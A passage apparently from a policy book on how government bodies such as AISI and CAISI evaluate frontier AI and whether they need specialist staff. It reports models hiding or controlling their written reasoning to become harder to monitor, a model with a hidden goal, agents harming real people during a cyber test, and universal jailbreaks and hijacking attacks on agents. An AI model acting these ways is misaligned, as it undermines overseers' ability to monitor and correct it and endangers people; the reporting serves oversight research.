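De Zoete's start-up investments raise a similar question. A conflict could arise even if none of those companies is a frontier developer, because a start-up may depend on one as a supplier or hope to be bought by one. His previous job is also relevant because he advised the science department on attracting investment from March to August 2026 and dealt with investors and business leaders. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked the department whether it had advertised that post or considered anyone else. The department did not answer, but said it had followed the recruitment rules.

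The government has been more open about Sovereign AI, its AI investment unit. When the unit appointed Suzanne Ashman as managing partner in August 2026, it published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), which described a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates. AISI could publish the same information for its chair, directors and research leaders with very little effort. Publishing every junior researcher's finances would be more intrusive and might deter recruits. For junior researchers, private declarations and a published rule on who may test a former employer's models would probably be enough.

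### The work generalists still do

About half of AISI's staff work in non-technical roles in policy, operations, security and delivery. Judging by the Director's duties, this work involves advising ministers, agreeing aims with other governments, managing public money, and keeping developers co-operative without losing the public's trust. Lawyers play an even larger part in Brussels, because a company can challenge a fine in court however good the evaluation behind it.

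Securing the class approvals was administrative work. A machine-learning researcher could explain why a good candidate would not wait months for an offer, but someone who understood civil service law had to turn that complaint into a business case and persuade a regulator that exists to prevent favouritism.

The first negotiations with AI companies required both administrative and technical knowledge. In 2023 Sunak announced that three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what the phrase meant. According to TIME, British officials asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and relations became strained. When it became clear that the government could run its tests through a chat interface, officials dropped the request and privately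 admitted that it had been a mistake.

Testing on the companies' own computers created another problem, because a company that watched the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. Reaching this agreement required enough technical knowledge to see why logs mattered and enough negotiating skill to get three competing companies to give them up. The anonymity may also have kept the companies from penalizing job applicants who had broken their models in testing, though nobody seems to have planned this.

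## What AI evaluation bodies have found, and who acts on it

Once the companies agreed not to log government tests, AISI's researchers could examine unreleased models in private. For two years they shared the results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 AISI published a summary of its work on more than 30 models.

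### What two years of testing found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on several kinds of test. Some were question sets marked automatically. Others gave a model software tools and a long task, such as getting through a simulated computer network. AISI's staff also posed as attackers to get past models' safeguards, and compared people who had a model's help with people who had only the internet. They normally ran each task ten times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

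AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent. Models passed that score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts, or about 61 percent. AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean 54 percent of the model group did. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

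In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of the cyber tasks that AISI rated as apprentice level. Two years later the best completed half of them, and one model had finished a task that would normally need someone with ten years' experience.

AISI also showed how much such scores depend on the tester. Its engineers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, and the model's cyber score rose by nearly ten percentage points. With these improvements, the model also needed to process only about an eighth as much text to reach a 25 percent success rate. A less skilled team would have found the same model weaker and reported it as safer than it was. This is some of the best evidence that evaluation needs specialists, because a generalist reading that team's report could not have spotted the error.

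AISI's staff found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. One system took an expert ten minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. More capable models were hardly any better defended. AISI concluded that safeguards depended mainly on how much work the company had put into them. This is useful to a minister, who can ask a company to do more.

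The published results are less useful for holding a particular company to account. AISI kept the details of its most dangerous tasks secret and did not set out to compare developers, so readers can't tell which developer's safeguards lasted ten minutes. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), presented the report as evidence, not policy advice. This is close to the principle that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and it leaves others to work out what should be done about the findings.

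In an accident during an AISI cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of the work around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the length of cyber task that models can finish doubles every five months, as AISI reported in May 2026, it grows by about 15 percent a month, so testing can fall behind even during a short pause. An experienced safety manager from a chemical plant might have asked earlier what would happen if agents acted outside the test environment.

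### A lead of four to seven months

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Users can cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded. A government therefore gains less by restricting a closed model when open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones.

AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

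If a government keeps a closed model off the market because the model is good at breaking into computers, something similar will probably be freely available in less than a year. Machine-learning researchers can measure that delay, but judging whether hospitals and water companies could fix their software in time requires people who know how those organisations buy and update their computers. Generalists in the health department may know more about how hospitals do this than anyone at AISI.

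### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, and often the reasoning the agent writes while planning, and can block an action before it causes harm. AISI's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws on 25 interviews with experts to describe how such oversight might get worse as models improve.

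AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models were solving harder problems without writing down their reasoning and, when asked to, were better at controlling what their written reasoning revealed.

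A generalist would have been unlikely to commission these tests, because no customer had complained and the models were getting better at everything customers cared about. Specialists predicted the problem from their knowledge of how models work, and measured it within seven months. The prediction and the measurement came from the same institution, so a second team should repeat the work. Still, the specialists noticed the hazard in time, whereas NISA in Japan never asked for the tsunami calculation.

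### CAISI's tests and their critics

CAISI has produced good technical work with a much smaller staff. In 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI's team then combined them with a "hijacking" attack, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI described the episode in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

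The attack required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and language models, and OpenAI's own engineers had missed it. This was the easiest kind of finding to act on, because OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as CAISI did.

CAISI's best-known public evaluation caused more argument. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 sets of tests. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey a hijacker's malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

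Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that American AI was superior and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no back door or spying but had presented ordinary weaknesses as a threat to national security.

Both sides could be right. Hartford mainly disputes what the numbers mean, and a 94 percent failure rate matters to a company choosing a model, whatever Lutnick concluded from it. But CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and it chose to compare American products with a foreign rival's. Good technicians can run such a comparison honestly, but they may have no control over why their superiors wanted it or how they announce it. People would find CAISI's criticism of Chinese models easier to trust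 if it published equally detailed tests of American ones.

### Checking a claim about cryptography

In December 2026 government specialists had to check two claims about AI and encryption in the same week. One came from Anthropic, which had published research on a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the new encryption standards meant to replace today's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the research did not threaten those standards and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

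The other claim was more serious. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI later said in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms.

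A generalist could easily have made the mistake of worrying about the attack in the published paper and dismissing the warning that gave no details. The NCSC could tell which was serious because it is part of GCHQ, which has employed mathematicians to make and break codes for generations. Britain already had these specialists, so it did not have to find them in an emergency or borrow them from the companies.

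The case was also unusually favourable to the specialists, because a competent person can check whether a mathematical attack works without trusting whoever found it. Few questions about AI safety are that clear. Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC had confirmed the discovery, which it learned about from the Americans through classified channels, so the public has to trust the NCSC.

The NSA and the NCSC agreed on the mathematics but responded differently. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems are due to move by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional". The two agencies protect different networks and may expect different enemies to find the weakness at different times. Ministers can reasonably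 question these judgements about risk even if they can't follow the proof.

### From a test result to a decision

AISI's finding about monitoring had a less direct route to anyone who could act on it. The researchers tested models before release with the developers' agreement, and AISI had their results when its two directors wrote to the Prime Minister at the end of November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

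The finding therefore reached the top of government quickly. Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and told AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Few of the specialists in earlier chapters had such access, and Brian Martin never passed on his warning about cladding.

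But nobody in that chain can require a developer to change anything. Suppose AISI finds that a new model hides its reasoning, and asks the developer to train it differently. The change might take months and make the model worse at tasks customers pay for. If the developer declines, AISI can tell ministers and publish a general warning, and ministers can ask again. The developer can also stop showing AISI its models, which gives AISI a reason to avoid pressing too hard. For decades, Britain's railway inspectors could likewise recommend changes but not require them.

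In October the British government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A developer could fall under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

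Smith's practical objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and may lose access to them. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. The difference between Britain and the EU, four releases in every hundred, is a rough guide to how many more releases stricter AI law might delay or prevent, though some of those delays probably have other causes, such as privacy law. That seems acceptable if the powers prevent a serious accident, though a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic tool might disagree.

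### Who can judge what companies file

In the EU a developer can't simply refuse, because the AI Office can fine it or make it withdraw the model from the market. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice under which they give the Office a report on each of their most capable models, describing its risks and the tests they ran. AISI has no right to see these reports.

The AI Office in Brussels still has to read these reports. A lawyer can tell whether a report covers every heading in the code, but it takes someone who has tested models to notice that the developer gave the model too little time to finish a task, or tools so poor that a low score is meaningless. AISI's two-week experiment shows how much these test conditions can matter. The Office has some staff with this experience, along with its scientific panel and contractors, but they have to cover every major developer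 and support colleagues who write guidance.

Three American states have passed laws that rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

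| Place | Main duty on the developer | Who judges the documents or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | None specific to frontier models, since access is voluntary | AISI's researchers |
| EU | Assess and reduce serious risks, and allow evaluation | The AI Office's staff, scientific panel and contractors |
| California | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Emergency-management officials, the attorney general and the public |
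| New York | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | A new office inside the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois | Undergo an annual audit, from 2028 | Independent auditors |

In California, AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Its officials know how to get help to people quickly, which would help if an AI system damaged a power grid, but they are unlikely to know whether a strange entry in an agent's log is a minor bug or an early sign of something serious.

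The California law partly makes up for this by requiring companies to publish their frameworks, so that university researchers, journalists and rival companies can read them and complain. It also protects employees who report a danger. With a whistleblower's evidence, the attorney general's lawyers could show that a company had broken its published promises without running any tests. Publication works less well when the promises are weak or the company removes the important parts as trade secrets.

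New York gave oversight of frontier AI to a regulator with years of experience demanding documents from powerful companies and checking them. Bank examiners would have to learn a new subject, but they already know how to recognize evasive answers. The new office's success will depend largely on hiring a few people who have tested AI models, and New York has to compete for them with San Francisco and London as well as with the AI companies.

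Smaller governments could also use another country's testers. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and one good evaluation could inform decisions by several governments. But developers gave AISI access on the understanding that it could not punish them, and they may give it less access if its findings can lead to EU fines.

### Giving AISI legal powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps in British law separates the lack of statutory access to models from the lack of any power to restrict or stop a release. This is helpful because a government could close one gap and not the other.

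AISI's clearest weakness is that it relies on companies to volunteer their models, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so. A right of access would fix this, and AISI would need few new skills to use it.

A power to stop releases would be a bigger change. AISI's staff would have to write decisions that could survive a court challenge, give companies a fair hearing and weigh the harm of keeping a useful model from the public. They and developers' engineers now fix flaws together, but would probably become more guarded with each other. The alkali inspectors both advised and policed factory owners, with mixed results. It may be better to give the power to a minister or a regulator, who would have to respond publicly to AISI's findings within a fixed time. The committee also warned that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right skills, and a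 new law alone would not provide them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed a different remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

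Evaluators who work on site could see things that a test before release misses. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and it makes some of the most important decisions during training. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to a model's internals and training data found its hidden goal. An official on site could ask for that access as soon as a doubt arises.

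American nuclear inspectors already work this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, pays them itself and normally moves them after no more than seven years. The source of their pay matters because Boeing's in-house checkers worked for Boeing, and some kept an alarming test result from the regulator. Rotation matters too, since the studies of medical-device factories suggest that inspectors become less reliable when they keep returning to the same firm, though in AI seven years is probably far too long.

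Three evaluators at each of five companies would cost a modest sum, about $2.9 million a year in salaries, at the roughly $195,000 per person that AISI and CAISI can pay. AISI could spare 15 people from its technical staff of over 100, but a team that size would use nearly 30 percent of CAISI's budget.

Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover, and rules that are expensive to follow can protect large firms from small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The objection is fair but doesn't apply equally to every part of the plan. A compulsory wait could help whichever company is ahead, but it is hard to see what Anthropic gains from a government inspector in its offices, except perhaps a better reputation.

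### Private evaluators and licences

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has some of the same skills as AISI and can hire without civil service rules. In November 2026 it published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

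METR evidently had the skill to do the work, and it told readers that evidence was missing. But the company chose the evaluator and decided what the public could see. A state evaluator with a right to the same evidence could have read the full version and told ministers whether the redacted parts supported the estimate.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety campaigners considered the bill too weak. Anthropic has a reasonable case, since very few organisations can evaluate frontier models and a slow licensing system might leave nobody allowed to do it. Without a licensing requirement, though, a developer could hire an evaluator that has never found a serious fault.

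The Grenfell inquiry recommended legal protection for the title of fire engineer for a similar reason. A degree or years of experience would be a poor test of an AI evaluator's competence, since the subject changes so quickly. A state body could instead give applicants a model with a fault that is known to the body but hidden from them, and license those who find it. It would need to change the fault each year.

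Even a licensed evaluator has a reason to please a client. Gujarat's factory auditors had the same incentive until researchers changed who chose and paid them. Illinois could make that change for its AI audits by collecting a fee from each developer and choosing the auditor itself. This would probably improve the audits more than requiring auditors to pass a demanding examination.

The leaked bill also shows how a legal test can decide which kind of expert matters. The government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge, who is a generalist in most subjects, would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. The company would know more about the model, could probably pay its witnesses more, and would win if the judge was unsure. The American drug law of 1938, by contrast, allowed Frances Kelsey to wait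 for the company to convince her.

### A reserve of outside experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed in November 2025 that the government keep a reserve of outside AI experts to call on in an emergency. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, so the government would not have to match a company's salary year-round.

The encryption discovery is a useful test of the reserve idea. Governments had to judge a technical claim within days, in secret, and could not consult anyone without a security clearance. A reserve would have helped only if its members already had clearances and had met the officials they would be advising. The people who know most about a company's model also tend to work there or for a competitor. In an emergency involving an Anthropic model, Anthropic's engineers would be the most useful members of the reserve, but they would also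 have the strongest reason to play down the problem, and Anthropic would want them back at work that week.

A reserve could still add people with rarer skills, such as hospital engineers or power grid specialists, whom an evaluation body couldn't keep busy full time. But a reserve can't notice a problem that nobody has reported, so it can only supplement permanent staff. The outside experts who wrote Japan's nuclear safety guides also worked very slowly.

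### AI tools as a substitute for specialists

If AI models can do specialist work, a government might not need many specialists. AISI's results give this idea some support. With a model's help, non-experts wrote virus protocols, which normally takes years of training. An official could presumably get similar help with reading a developer's safety report.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work closer to an official's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research on AI, and its staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their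 first attempt and miss the most important findings.

An 82 percent report would be good enough for many purposes, but a generalist would have trouble finding the missing 18 percent. Epoch's staff could see what was missing because they do that work themselves. The models were little help with this because they ranked their own output above better work by humans. An official who asked a model to write an assessment and then to judge it might be reassured without good reason.

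Missing the most important finding is an especially serious fault in oversight. In a 300-page report, omitting the one test that went wrong does far more harm to a regulator's work than an error in a table.

Epoch used a high standard, however, and many officials have nobody who meets it to ask. Without an AI tool, California's emergency office may have no technical reading of a company's report at all. A generalist could use a model to list the tests a careful developer would normally run, compare the list with the report, and write to the company about the gaps. This makes it much easier to apply Milgrom's rule of treating silence as bad news. The company has to answer the letter, so a mistake by the model wastes some time but is unlikely to hide a danger.

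These tools will also improve, and Epoch's scores could be out of date within months. Better models would not remove the conflict of interest, since the best ones come from the companies under investigation. An official can reduce the conflict by using one developer's model to examine another's report. But if developers train their models in similar ways, the models may miss the same problems, and only someone who understands that training would suspect it.
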